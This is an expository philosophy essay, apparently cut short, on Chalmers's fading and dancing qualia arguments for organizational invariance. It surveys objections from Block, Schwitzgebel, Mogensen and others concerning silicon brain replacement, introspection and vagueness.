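# Fading and Dancing Qualia: How Much Functional Organization Fixes Experience?

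## Conscious experience, functional organization and the invariance principle

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Philosophers use the word (singular "quale") in several ways, and some disputes about qualia are only about usage. Daniel Dennett, for example, used it for qualities that are nonphysical, impossible to describe and known infallibly by the person who has them, and he denied that any exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* distinguishes four senses and adopts the broadest, in which qualia are what a person notices when attending to what it is like to be in a mental state. Few people doubt that qualia exist in that sense.

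Most philosophers also accept that qualia depend on the physical world in some lawful way, but they disagree about which physical properties qualia depend on. Some have proposed the brain's biochemistry, others quantum effects. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) argued that they depend on functional organization, which is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of. If he is right, brain chemistry matters to experience only because it maintains that pattern, and silicon chips that maintained the same pattern would give rise to the same experience.

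### Functional organization and its realizations

Chalmers specifies a functional organization by fixing only the number of components, the number of possible states for each component, and the rules of dependence. These rules determine each component's next state from the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and the system's outputs from the previous states of its components. The specification leaves open the size of the components, their material and the physical nature of their states.

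A very small system is enough to show the idea. Take a device with a button, a lamp and two components, A and B, each of which can be at 0 or at 1. Time runs in steps. A goes to 1 if someone is pressing the button and to 0 if nobody is. B flips if A is at 1 and stays put if A is at 0. The lamp is lit at the next step if B is at 1 now. The rules yield this table:

| A and B now | A and B next, button free | A and B next, button pressed | Lamp next |
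|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | off |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | on |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | off |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | on |

When both components are at 0, one short press sets A to 1, then B to 1, and the lamp comes on three steps after the press. It stays on until somebody presses again.

A physical system realizes this organization if it divides into two parts with two states each, and if these parts interact with each other and with the button and lamp as the rules require. Two electrical relays could do this. Two clerks with a flag each could also do it, if the first raises her flag whenever a bell rings and the second changes the position of his whenever he sees hers up. The relays and the clerks have the same functional organization, even though they have almost nothing physical in common.

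The match has to cover what would happen as well as what does happen. A film of two flags going up and down in the right order does not realize the organization, because it would run on unchanged if the bell rang at another moment. Chalmers (2012) uses this point in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, to answer Hilary Putnam, who had argued that almost any physical object implements every simple automaton if one maps the object's successive states conveniently onto the automaton's. Such a mapping fits only the sequence that occurred, but an implementation has to satisfy every conditional in the table, including those whose conditions never occur. The lamp device has eight conditionals (four joint states, each with the button free or pressed). A system of 1,000 components with ten states each has at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the chance that an arbitrary object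 such as a wall satisfies them all is negligible.

Chalmers uses the term combinatorial-state automaton for a description like the one above, in which the system's state is a list of component states and each component has its own rule. A finite-state automaton represents the system's whole state with a single label. Renaming the four rows of the table P, Q, R and S turns the description of the lamp device into a finite-state automaton. The new table predicts the lamp just as well, but it no longer includes A and B.

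### The principle

Two systems can obey the same rules and still differ at a given moment. Suppose two copies of the lamp device both start with A at 0, but B starts at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. If both get the same presses, their lamps will always disagree after the first step. Chalmers gives the example of a sleeping twin, who might share his organization but does not share his experiences. He therefore counts two systems as functional isomorphs only if they have the same functional organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states at the time in question. For a brain, he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough.

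According to the principle of organizational invariance, if a system has conscious experiences, any functional isomorph of it has qualitatively identical experiences.

The principle is conditional, so it does not imply that the lamp device feels anything. It applies to a system that has experience, in practice a human being, and implies that every isomorph of that system has experience too. This is a substantial claim, since most properties do not carry over in this way. Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that leaves the causal pattern intact, such as moving the system, stretching it, or replacing small parts with others that do the same local job. Flying is not an organizational invariant, because an aeroplane on the ground can keep its whole causal pattern. Digestion is not one either, because if the stomach's parts are replaced with metal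 ones that preserve the pattern of interaction, at some point no food gets broken down. It is not obviously wrong to expect experience to behave like digestion, so the principle needs an argument.

### Absent qualia and inverted qualia

The principle could fail in two ways. A functional isomorph of a conscious person might have no experience at all (absent qualia), or it might have a different kind of experience, such as blue experiences where the person has red ones (inverted qualia).

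The best-known case for absent qualia is in Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*. Block imagines a body that looks human but has no brain. Radio links connect its nerves to the people of China, by his count a billion. Together they carry out a machine table for somebody's mind, a long list of instructions such as "in state G, on input 17, produce output 191 and go to state M". Each citizen handles one entry. Satellites display the letter of the current state where everybody can see it, and when that letter and the incoming signal match a citizen's entry, the citizen sends the output and changes the letter. For an hour or so, the system is functionally equivalent to the person whose mind the table describes. Block thinks there is at least a prima facie doubt whether there is anything it is like to be this system.

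Retellings of Block's thought experiment tend to change the set-up. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on qualia, the participants function like neurons and the radio links like synapses, so the population duplicates the causal organization of a brain. In Block's own version, the state of the whole is a single displayed letter, as in the P, Q, R, S table for the lamp, and the citizens correspond to entries in a table rather than parts of a brain. Such a nation could match a person's behaviour without being an isomorph of the person's brain at the level of neurons. If that is the level the invariance principle concerns, Chalmers could call the nation unconscious and keep his principle. He could not do this for the version with one citizen per neuron, and he does not try to, since he accepts that a suitably organized population would be conscious.

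The table version would also require too many people. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, recounts Paul and Patricia Churchland's objection that a table adequate to the complexity of a mind would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 people, which is about the number of joint states of a hundred million on-off parts. It is hard to know how much weight to give an intuition about a population that large. Using one person per neuron would take about 10¹¹ people, which is far fewer but still too many.

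Chalmers replies that intuition is a poor guide here, since it seems just as strange that a mass of neurons should give rise to experience, and it does. Block anticipated this and grants that, on its face, grey matter is no more plausible a seat of qualia than a troop of little men. But people know from their own case that brains have qualia, he argues, and nobody knows this about the nation. He adds that its builders designed it to mimic a person, so its winces can be explained without pain. Both points seem fair. They leave no evidence that the nation has qualia, but they are not evidence that it lacks them. Chalmers calls the result a stand-off, and he devised his two stories of gradual brain replacement to break it.

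The idea of inverted qualia is much older. In 1689, John Locke supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and neither could ever discover the difference. Alex Byrne explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* that the example does not quite work for human beings, because human colour experience is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, and people can distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. Someone with every hue exchanged for its opposite would judge the most vivid "blues" lighter than the most vivid "yellows", which would eventually reveal the inversion. Defenders of the example have therefore turned to other creatures. Sydney Shoemaker proposed people who see only black, white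 and grey, for whom a swap is easier to arrange, and Block proposed beings much like us whose colour experience lacks these asymmetries.

Two people with inverted colour experiences would count against Chalmers's invariance principle only if their functional organization matched component by component. Matching behaviour is not enough, because two people who sort and name colours alike may differ in how their brains do it, just as two computers can multiply any pair of numbers correctly while running different programs. A functionalist can then attribute the difference in experience to the difference in organization. A silicon isomorph whose colour experiences were wholly foreign to human beings, rather than merely swapped, would also contradict the principle.

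### Which kind of possibility is at issue

Descriptions of absent and inverted qualia need not contain a contradiction. Whether this counts against a claim depends on which kind of possibility the claim concerns. A situation is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is naturally possible if the actual laws of nature allow it (Chalmers also says "empirically" or "nomologically" possible). An apple that leaves the branch and drifts upwards is logically possible but not naturally possible.

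Chalmers is willing to concede that absent and inverted qualia are logically possible, but he denies that they are naturally possible. He is looking for a law that links organization to experience in the actual world, and a coherent story in which a law fails is no evidence against it, just as imagining a world without relativity doesn't refute Einstein. The same holds for philosophical zombies, which are molecule-for-molecule duplicates of conscious people but have no experience. Philosophers who take zombies seriously do not normally claim that the laws of nature permit them, and can agree that any actual physical duplicate of a conscious person would be conscious. If the mere intelligibility of absent qualia refuted the invariance principle, the intelligibility of zombies would refute that modest belief too.

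Block had a different purpose. He was attacking theories on which pain is identical to a functional state, and he states that his argument requires only metaphysical possibility. Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case, which is not quite the same as being free of contradiction. For example, gold could not have had a different atomic number, although nobody could discover this by reflection alone. If pain is identical to a functional state, there is no possible situation with one and not the other, so a single such possibility is enough to refute the theory. It is not enough to refute a law of nature, so Block could be right that pain is not identical to a functional state even if Chalmers is right about the law.

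### A law that leaves the mind-body problem open

Chalmers separates the question of how strong the link between the physical and experience is from the question of which physical properties go with which experiences. Physicalists and property dualists disagree about the first. Physicalists hold that experience is nothing over and above the physical, so the link could not have failed to hold. Property dualists hold that experiences are further properties of the world, and that contingent laws, comparable to the law of gravity, tie them to physical properties. The invariance principle answers only the second question. A dualist can accept it as a law of nature that attaches experiences to patterns of organization, and a physicalist can accept it as following from what experience is. But a physicalist who identifies pain with one particular type of neural activity will reject it, and so will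 a dualist who holds that the laws attach experience to biochemistry.

Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism. It holds that functional organization suffices for experience as a matter of natural necessity, but leaves open whether experience is anything more than organization. Functionalism in its usual form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it, makes the stronger claim that a state is a pain solely because of the role it plays. Chalmers does not think his arguments could establish this. They start from the empirical fact that he or some other biological system has experiences of a certain kind, and extend it to isomorphs. Even if that extension were conclusive, it would not show that brains had to give rise to experience.

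### Which descriptions keep enough

Under the principle, a description of a conscious person can omit the brain's chemistry and material and still determine what the person feels, but it must include some details that aren't needed for prediction. The P, Q, R, S table is enough to predict the lamp's behavior perfectly, and a box with a single four-position dial would satisfy it. But by Chalmers' definition, the box has a different functional organization from the relays and the clerks. Any real system can be described in many ways, some more detailed than others, and the principle is clear only to the extent that it specifies which description to use.

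Writers sympathetic to Chalmers still question that choice. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) keeps organizational invariance but requires us to identify the relevant organization by criteria internal to the system's dynamics and test it by intervening on the system, whereas Chalmers merely postulates a level of abstraction. Its companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), likewise requires an organization that belongs to the system and not to an observer's way of describing it. Even with that settled, we would still need to know how much detail a description can leave out before two systems that share it might differ in what they experience. This question is most pressing for descriptions that keep only what is needed to predict a system's behaviour.

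## The fading qualia argument

Chalmers assumes, in order to refute it, that absent qualia are naturally possible, so that a functional isomorph of him could have no experience at all. He also supposes that this isomorph lacks experience because its parts are silicon chips instead of neurons. He calls it Robot and asks what would happen to experience in a series of systems leading from him to Robot in very small steps.

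Chalmers credits earlier replacement stories of this kind to Zenon Pylyshyn, Steven Savitt and Tom Cuda, who discussed them between 1980 and 1985, and to John Searle, who told one in 1992. Chalmers at first thought the fading qualia argument was the weaker of his two arguments, but the philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) that Chalmers has since changed his mind. Mogensen calls it perhaps the strongest argument for thinking that a conscious system need not be made of any particular material.

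### The replacement series

First, a chip replaces a single neuron and produces the same outputs as the neuron would for the same inputs. Its neighbours are still neurons, so it needs transducers that convert electrical signals and ions into digital form, and effectors that convert its output back. Next, a second chip replaces an adjacent neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the converters between them are no longer needed. Chips replace more neurons in the same way, leaving biochemical processes only outside the silicon region and at its edge, until no neurons remain. If glial cells, which support neurons, also contribute to the organization, chips replace them too.

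Every system in the series has the same functional organization as Chalmers, so each behaves as he would. He imagines himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by shouting fans and players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot, at the same game, cheers and complains in the same words and by assumption feels nothing. Chalmers gives the name Joe to a system partway between them, whose experience has dwindled but not disappeared. Perhaps Joe sees a faded pink where Chalmers sees bright red. Joe hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a twinge, and shades of red that look different to Chalmers look alike to him. Yet Joe exclaims at how vivid the uniforms are, and he may complain about the noise.

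The argument then runs as follows:

1. If a functional isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience, there could be a series of isomorphs leading from the person to it, in which neighbours differ by one replaced neuron.
2. Along that series, experience would either vanish at a single step or fade through intermediate stages.
3. It is implausible that experience would vanish at a single step.
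4. It is implausible that experience would fade, because some system in the series would then be conscious, rational and attentive, and still be badly wrong about what it was experiencing.
5. So it is implausible that a functional isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience.

Chalmers does not offer this argument as a proof. An opponent can still hold that absent qualia are possible by accepting one of the outcomes Chalmers finds implausible. He aims to show that this view is harder to accept than the opponent expected.

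One could replace the neurons with tiny people who pass signals to each other, rather than with silicon chips. The result would resemble the version of Block's nation with one citizen per neuron. These people could then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single clerk did all the work with marks on paper. If every step preserves the causal organization, Chalmers thinks the same reasoning applies and the system, rather than the clerk, has experiences.

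Whether a chip could copy a neuron closely enough is a separate empirical question. If no chip could, there would be no silicon isomorphs of people, and the invariance principle would not apply to silicon.

### Why the argument is not a simple sorites

A long series of tiny changes brings to mind the sorites paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so removing grains one at a time until a single grain is left still leaves a heap. The corresponding argument about experience would be that Chalmers is conscious, and replacing one neuron never makes a conscious system unconscious, so Robot is conscious.

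Chalmers does not use that middle premise. He allows, at least for the sake of argument, that experience might dwindle until a single replacement removed the last faint trace of it. He objects to an earlier stage of fading, at which a system has much-reduced experience but describes it as rich. He needs one such system in the series, and it would be just as problematic if its neighbours differed from it by a million neurons. The small size of the steps matters only to his case against sudden disappearance.

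So the standard diagnosis of a sorites, that it depends on ignoring borderline cases, does not immediately refute the argument. Mogensen agrees that the reasoning does not have the form of a sorites, but he thinks that the series contains borderline cases of consciousness and that Chalmers has overlooked what they would be like.

### Could experience vanish at a single step?

If experience vanished at one step, a technician could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping a single neuron with its chip, back and forth. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre. Any point of disappearance, such as 50 or 25 per cent neural, would be arbitrary, and one could divide the step further until replacing a few molecules was enough to end experience. He also thinks a sudden disappearance would require brute discontinuities in the laws of nature, unlike any now known.

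The blinking is the least persuasive of these considerations. Mogensen points out that some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in discrete frames with gaps between them. If it does, nobody notices the gaps, because nobody is conscious during them. Unnoticed blinking might then be normal. The charge of discontinuity remains, and Chalmers anticipates the objection that in many physical systems a tiny change in one quantity produces a huge change in another. He replies that the dependence in such systems is still continuous, so there are intermediate cases with intermediate values. Experience that depended on neurons in this way would fade, if only over a narrow range.

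Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that this overlooks something about systems that change over time. What usually matters about such a system is where it settles, since it spends most of its time there. The states in which it can settle may change abruptly even when the equations that govern it are continuous. They illustrate this with an imagined law for the vividness of experience, H:

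dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here L stands for the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values. H stays constant when the right-hand side is zero, which is always the case at H = 0. The other solutions satisfy H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2 and exist only if L is at least −0.25. The larger positive solution is stable, so H returns to it after a small disturbance. As L falls from 0 to −0.2, this solution falls from 1 to about 0.85, and at −0.25 it is about 0.71. Just below −0.25, no positive solution exists, and H falls towards 0. This kind of abrupt change in the possible resting states is called a bifurcation.

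In the model, one system in the replacement series settles at a vividness of 0.71, while its neighbour, with one fewer neuron, settles at 0. None of the model's laws contains a jump. This seems to weaken Chalmers's case, because neighbouring systems could then differ greatly in their settled experience without the brute discontinuities he objected to.

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation, and say only that one should not assume otherwise. He adds that H still passes through every value from 0.71 down to 0, and that how quickly it does so depends on further assumptions. Only the stability of certain values changes discontinuously, and stability is arguably not a magnitude, whereas Chalmers's claim about natural laws concerned magnitudes. One also could not say that only stable values of H count as experience, since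 any vividness above zero means that some experience is present.

The model also includes some of the gradual fading that Chalmers finds implausible. If an intact brain is at L = 0, vividness drops by 29 per cent before experience suddenly disappears, and none of the systems along the way reports any loss. An opponent would also have to explain why L should depend on the number of neurons, given that the chips do exactly the same work. Sebastián and Martínez have shown that sudden disappearance is less outlandish than Chalmers suggested, but they have given no reason to expect it.

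### Searle's trapped subject

Fading would be less strange if Joe knew about it. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), imagines a patient who does know. As surgeons put more silicon into the brain, the patient's field of experience shrinks, but their behaviour stays normal. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that everything is going dark, but hears their own voice, outside their control, saying that they see a red object. In this version, the patient's beliefs about the experience are true, but their speech and actions no longer reflect those beliefs.

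Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could support these beliefs. Amazement, the desire to cry out and the thought "I can't see anything" are new mental states. Unless one is a very strong kind of dualist, one must accept that new mental states correspond to some change in how the system functions, and there is no such change. The remaining neurons are a subset of the original ones and function just as they did when they supported the thought that this was a nice basketball game. The chips are also unlikely to support the new beliefs, especially on Searle's view, since he doubts that silicon could support a mind in this way.

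This reply seems right, as far as it goes. Someone who thinks beliefs also require neural tissue could say that Joe loses beliefs as his neurons are replaced, but losing beliefs would not horrify him. Searle also considers a version in which the silicon gradually paralyses or otherwise impairs the patient. Chalmers sets it aside because such a patient would no longer be a functional isomorph.

If Joe's experience fades, he does not find out. On any account that ties judgment to functioning, he believes he is having the vivid experiences he reports. Fading is not odd in itself. Experience fades when people fall asleep, and it presumably gets poorer as one goes back along the evolutionary line from humans to trilobites. But in those cases functioning changes too. A sleepy person does not judge that she is wide awake and having intense experiences, unless she begins to dream, in which case she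 may well be having them. A dog with poorer colour experience than a human is also worse at telling colours apart, whereas Joe can still discriminate every shade that Chalmers can.

### Would Joe be right about his own experience?

The argument therefore depends mainly on a premise about introspection, the capacity to tell what one is currently experiencing. Chalmers holds that conscious beings can generally judge their experience accurately if they are rational and not distracted. He means this as an empirical regularity and accepts that exceptions are conceivable. Joe would be an extreme exception, since he is wrong about nearly everything he feels and cannot find out.

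In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) asks whom the argument is supposed to persuade. It is for people who are undecided about whether Robot is conscious. These people do not accept Robot's report that its experiences are vivid, because otherwise they would need no argument. Yet Chalmers asks them to accept Joe's report. Joe's and Robot's reports come from the same functional organization, and somewhere between them are two systems that differ very little, one of which may be slightly conscious and the other not at all. Someone who distrusts the second system's reports has no obvious reason to trust the first's. One can start by trusting Chalmers's own reports and extend that trust down the series, or start by distrusting Robot's and extend that distrust up the series. Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the set-up that favours either.

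Chalmers could answer that his regularity covers only conscious beings, so it applies to Joe but not to Robot, because in Robot's case, he says, there is "nobody in there to be wrong". This is a reason to treat the two differently, but it doesn't show that the regularity holds for conscious beings whose experience doesn't match their functioning. An opponent of the invariance principle would say that Joe is such a being.

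Schwitzgebel also explains why, on the opponent's assumptions, one should expect Joe to be wrong. Suppose a single brain module does the introspecting by querying other regions to detect, say, an experience of red. Joe's module is still biological, but his occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, is silicon and produces no red experience. The silicon lobe returns the same signal as the old one did, because that is what having the same local function means, so the module registers red. Schwitzgebel admits that real introspection is surely messier, but any process that works by receiving signals will be open to the same error. A guarantee that introspection never errs would not help Chalmers either, because the question would then be whether Joe is really introspecting or only producing the words that usually result from introspection.

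The same objection applies to Chalmers's second argument, in which a switch exchanges a neural circuit for a silicon one while the person is paying attention. Even if the silicon circuit produced a different colour experience, it would send the same signal as the neural one. Schwitzgebel compares this with someone who looks at a red tree through a device that turns the red light green. Even if her eyesight were excellent, nobody would be surprised that she judged the tree to be green. He then considers whether experience depends instead on what the introspecting module itself represents. In that case the switch would have to replace the module, and the person would have no concept or memory suited to registering the difference.

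Ned Block makes a related charge in *The border between seeing and thinking* (2023). Chalmers says that Joe has no functional pathology because he is functionally isomorphic to a healthy person. According to Mogensen, Block thinks that on a natural reading Joe does have a pathology, since his introspective processes are misfiring completely, producing reports of experiences he is not having. Defining pathology only in terms of fine-grained functional organization begs the question, because the dispute is about whether anything important about the mind could vary while that organization stays fixed. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs to give the premise more support. He still thinks that there is something obviously bizarre about Joe, and says he would not be surprised if somebody repaired the argument.

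Chalmers does consider real patients who are badly wrong about their experience: people with Anton syndrome, or blindness denial, who are blind but insist that they can see. He answers that their capacity to form beliefs is damaged, and that such a person might equally believe that he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, is thoughtful, has coherent beliefs and shows no sign of confabulation. The reply is fair against the crude objection that nobody could be so mistaken. But, as Mogensen notes, the syndrome gives Chalmers some reason to explain why unnoticed blindness is so much harder to accept in Joe than in a patient. The answer has to be that Joe's cognition is intact, which again raises Block's question about what counts as intact.

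All the evidence for reliable introspection comes from human beings, who have had both normal functional organization and ordinary neurons. It fits equally well with the hypothesis that normal organization is enough for accurate introspection and the hypothesis that neurons are also required. The first hypothesis is simpler, which is some reason to prefer it, but simplicity alone is unlikely to persuade the argument's intended audience, which already suspects that experience may not track function so closely. Schwitzgebel accepts Chalmers's conclusion for a different reason. He thinks that if the universe contains many behaviourally sophisticated species of very different construction, humans are unlikely to be among the few made of materials that support experience.

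### Indeterminate consciousness

Most of these critics accept that Joe has faint experiences and argue about whether he could be mistaken about them. Schwitzgebel mentions in passing that the idea of faint experience may be wrong. An experience of tepid pink differs in content from an experience of bright red, but it is no less an experience. Mogensen grants Chalmers's premise about introspection and bases his reply on an account of fading that doesn't involve experiences of tepid pink.

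If consciousness is a kind of brain activity, in the way that water is liquid H₂O rather than any clear, drinkable liquid, then Chalmers's experience at the game, E, is a particular large-scale pattern of brain activity, N. Experiences with a different character would be different patterns. As the chips go in, N never turns into one of those, because the overall activity stays the same. But the material of the active parts changes, so it becomes less and less clear that the pattern counts as brain activity. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, bit by bit, while keeping its shape. At some stage there is no fact of the matter about whether there is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else.

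Early systems in the series, then, definitely have E. For later systems, it is indeterminate whether they have E and definite that they have no other experience, so it is indeterminate whether they have any experience. Systems towards the end definitely have none. No system in the series definitely has a washed-out version of E. If Joe, in the middle, has any experience, it is the vivid one he describes, rather than a faint one he mistakes for vivid.

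This avoids fading, but whether experience must still vanish at some step depends on how one understands vagueness. On one widely discussed theory, supervaluationism, a vague word can acceptably be made precise in many ways, and a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose that one could acceptably draw the line for "brain activity" anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent silicon. (The figures are only for illustration.) A system with 20 per cent silicon has brain activity wherever the line falls, so it is true that it has E. At 50 per cent, the line can fall on either side, so the sentence "this system has E" is neither true nor false. One can still say that it is about half true, since it holds for about half of the acceptable lines, and in that sense consciousness disappears gradually. The claim that one system has E and the next does not holds only if the line falls exactly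 between them, so it is not true of any neighbouring pair.

Joe will insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen does not find this worrying, because Robot insists on the same thing, and anyone who denies the invariance principle has already accepted that. The regularity that Chalmers relies on concerns conscious beings, and no system in the series is both truly describable as conscious and wrong about what its experience is like. There are no uncontroversial examples of beings that are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, so no one could have learned from such examples how good their introspection is.

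Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that Joe's experience has the same quality as the original but that there is less of it, roughly as there is less pain when fewer people suffer. Mogensen thinks this is not enough by itself. If the quality of experience stays the same to the end of the series while its quantity drops, then Robot is conscious. If the quality stays the same until the last step and then vanishes, experience has still disappeared suddenly.

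Mogensen's own proposal implies that there may be no fact of the matter about whether it is like anything to be Joe. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find this hard to make sense of. It seems to them that Joe must have either some experience, however slight, or none. Mogensen answers that explicit arguments for this intuition are few and face serious difficulties. He also argues that, because life developed by small steps from single cells to human beings, a sharp line between the last unconscious ancestor and the first conscious one would be incredible. Functionalists can reason in a similar way. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, describes the view that experience is cognition as it seems from the inside, which implies that experience evolved gradually along with sensing, acting and learning.

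His more pointed reply is that "brain activity" is obviously vague, so anyone who finds it plausible that consciousness is a kind of brain activity has a reason to expect borderline cases. Insisting at the outset that there are none comes close to assuming that such theories are false, which is what the argument was supposed to show. This seems to be the strongest part of his case. It doesn't refute the intuition that there are no borderline cases, but Chalmers cannot use that intuition against biological theories without an independent argument for it.

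### The fading inscription

Epistemicists reject truth-value gaps and hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary, although people cannot know where it is. On that view, some particular neuron makes the difference between brain activity and its absence, and on Mogensen's picture the experience then disappears in one step. Supervaluationists face a milder version of the problem. No particular system is definitely the last conscious one, but the sentence "there is a last conscious system somewhere in the series" is still true because it holds wherever one draws the line. Mogensen therefore also argues that sudden disappearance need not be absurd.

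He imagines writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil, over and over down a page, pressing more lightly each time until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but as long as there is a sentence to read, it describes the socks as bright yellow. The vehicle, meaning the thing that carries the content, fades, while the content stays constant until it disappears.

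Experiences also have contents. Chalmers's experience represents the players' uniforms as bright yellow, though the experience itself is presumably not yellow. Mogensen suggests that replacing neurons might degrade the vehicle as lighter pressure degrades the writing. Joe's experience would go on representing bright uniforms and a loud crowd until some replacement left no vehicle at all. The final loss would be sudden but not mysterious, since writing also loses its content suddenly when the pressure becomes too light to leave a legible mark.

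To explain why Joe would not notice that the vehicle was wearing out, Mogensen relies on an observation about introspection that goes back at least to G. E. Moore in 1903. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they end up attending to the blue of the sky. They seem to access their experiences mainly through what those experiences represent, and becoming aware of anything else about them is at least rare or difficult. If Joe's experiences have the same content as the original ones, his failure to detect a difference is not a serious lapse.

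The observation is more convincing for colour than for pain. When someone attends to a throbbing headache, it is less obvious that she is attending to something the headache represents, and it is hard to imagine a headache becoming a worse vehicle for the same content. Some philosophers treat pain as representing the state of the body, and Mogensen could follow them. The analogy still answers the complaint that sudden disappearance would be arbitrary. An epistemicist already believes that a single grain can determine whether something is a heap, so she has no special reason to be embarrassed if a single neuron can determine whether something is a brain.

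### Neural holism

So far the order of replacement has not mattered. But suppose the surgeons first replace all the neurons that encode visual information, leaving those that encode sounds, pains and everything else untouched. A biological theorist would presumably then say that Joe still hears the crowd and feels the headache but definitely sees nothing. In that case he has a large and definite gap in his experience without knowing it, and Chalmers's argument is just as strong as before.

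Mogensen blocks this with an assumption he calls neural holism. On this view, the parts of the brain that encode sounds or pains produce conscious experiences only as parts of a large-scale pattern of brain activity that joins information from many regions into one coherent representation. If the overall pattern in Joe still counts as brain activity, he has the whole original experience, including the visual part. If it does not, he has none of it. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he hears sounds or feels pains. So there is no stage at which he definitely hears but definitely does not see.

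Mogensen explains why this does not imply that people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex also have no experience. Their brains form a coherent overall pattern that lacks visual information, so they have a complete experience without sight. In Joe, silicon supplies the visual information, which still contributes to the whole. Only Joe's case raises doubt about whether the overall pattern is biological, because tissue has been replaced.

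Neural holism draws support from phenomenal holism, the view that the parts of a person's total experience at a time are conscious only because they belong to that whole. If total experiences are large-scale patterns of brain activity, and their parts are parts of those patterns, neural holism follows. Phenomenal holism would explain why everything a person experiences at one time seems to belong to a single experience. It also fits the global neuronal workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available across regions. Stanislas Dehaene, the theory's best-known defender, does not think that consciousness requires neurons, so a biological theorist who draws on the theory has to add that requirement. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats, so it is awkward for him to resist this part of the reply.

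The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that local activity in the back of the brain, in which signals loop back to earlier stages of processing, is enough for visual experience. Total experience would then be assembled from parts that are conscious in their own right, and replacing the visual neurons could remove sight without affecting hearing. But on such a theory, the rest of the brain may have no access to some of these local experiences. A healthy, attentive person could then have experiences she was unable to report, which would count against Chalmers's premise about introspection even without any neurons being replaced. Block, who defends a biological theory, accepts a similar local view and is willing to give up the premise.

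Mogensen concludes that those who accept holism cannot use the fading qualia argument against biological theories, and that those who reject holism often do so for reasons that undermine the argument in another way. He allows that there may be a position that avoids both problems. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee, for example, has argued against holism without relying on local theories like Lamme's, and thinks that the global workspace theory is compatible with experiences that are conscious independently of the whole. A defender of Chalmers's argument would need a view like this, on which experiences can disappear one at a time from a half-silicon brain, yet a rational and attentive person can still report their experiences accurately.

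## The dancing qualia argument

If the fading qualia argument succeeds, a functional isomorph of a conscious person is conscious, but its experiences might still differ from that person's. Suppose Chalmers sees red when he looks at an apple and his silicon isomorph sees blue. Along the replacement series between them, the experience might pass through shades of purple, and Chalmers accepts that the systems in the middle would pose no special problem. Unlike Joe's experiences, theirs can be as intense as they say and have all the distinctions they claim. They apply the word "red" to an experience unlike the one Chalmers has, but so does anyone with inverted qualia, and this alone does not put a person out of touch with their own experience.

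*Let's Dance!* (van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, 1998), a critique of the dancing qualia argument, explains why Chalmers needs it. What people think and say limits which experiences they could plausibly be having, but more than one set of experiences may fit. Someone may be unable to say what is distinctive about a single experience of red but still be able to say whether two colour experiences are the same. Chalmers therefore devised a case in which one person has both experiences in turn.

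### Ten steps from red to blue

Chalmers assumes, again to refute it, that two functional isomorphs can have different experiences. He picks out the points in the series at which chips have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. He then claims that at least two neighbouring systems must have experiences different enough that a single person who had both could tell them apart. This holds whether the experience changes smoothly along the series or in jumps.

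Let one unit be the smallest difference in colour experience that a person can notice, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same size for all colours. If none of the ten changes were noticeable, each would be smaller than one unit, and they would total less than ten units. Red and blue are further apart than that, so at least one change must be noticeable. In general, if the experiences at the two ends differ by D units and there are n steps, at least one step covers D/n units or more.

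The number ten is not special. With fewer steps, the argument excludes milder inversions, but each step replaces more of the brain:

| Share of the brain replaced per step | Number of steps | Inversions that could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | under 20 units |
| 10% | 10 | under 10 units |
| 25% | 4 | under 4 units |
| 50% | 2 | under 2 units |

Chalmers cannot make the share very large, because he wants to swap one system's circuit for its neighbour's inside a single person. If he swapped half the brain, one could reasonably say that the swap created a new person, and nobody would expect a new person to notice a change. He thinks the share could perhaps be as high as 20 or 25 per cent before this becomes a problem.

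He also points out that experience is unlikely to depend equally on every part of the brain. If colour experience depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex, surgeons could replace that whole area at once and leave most of the brain untouched. The argument would then exclude even the mildest noticeable inversion.

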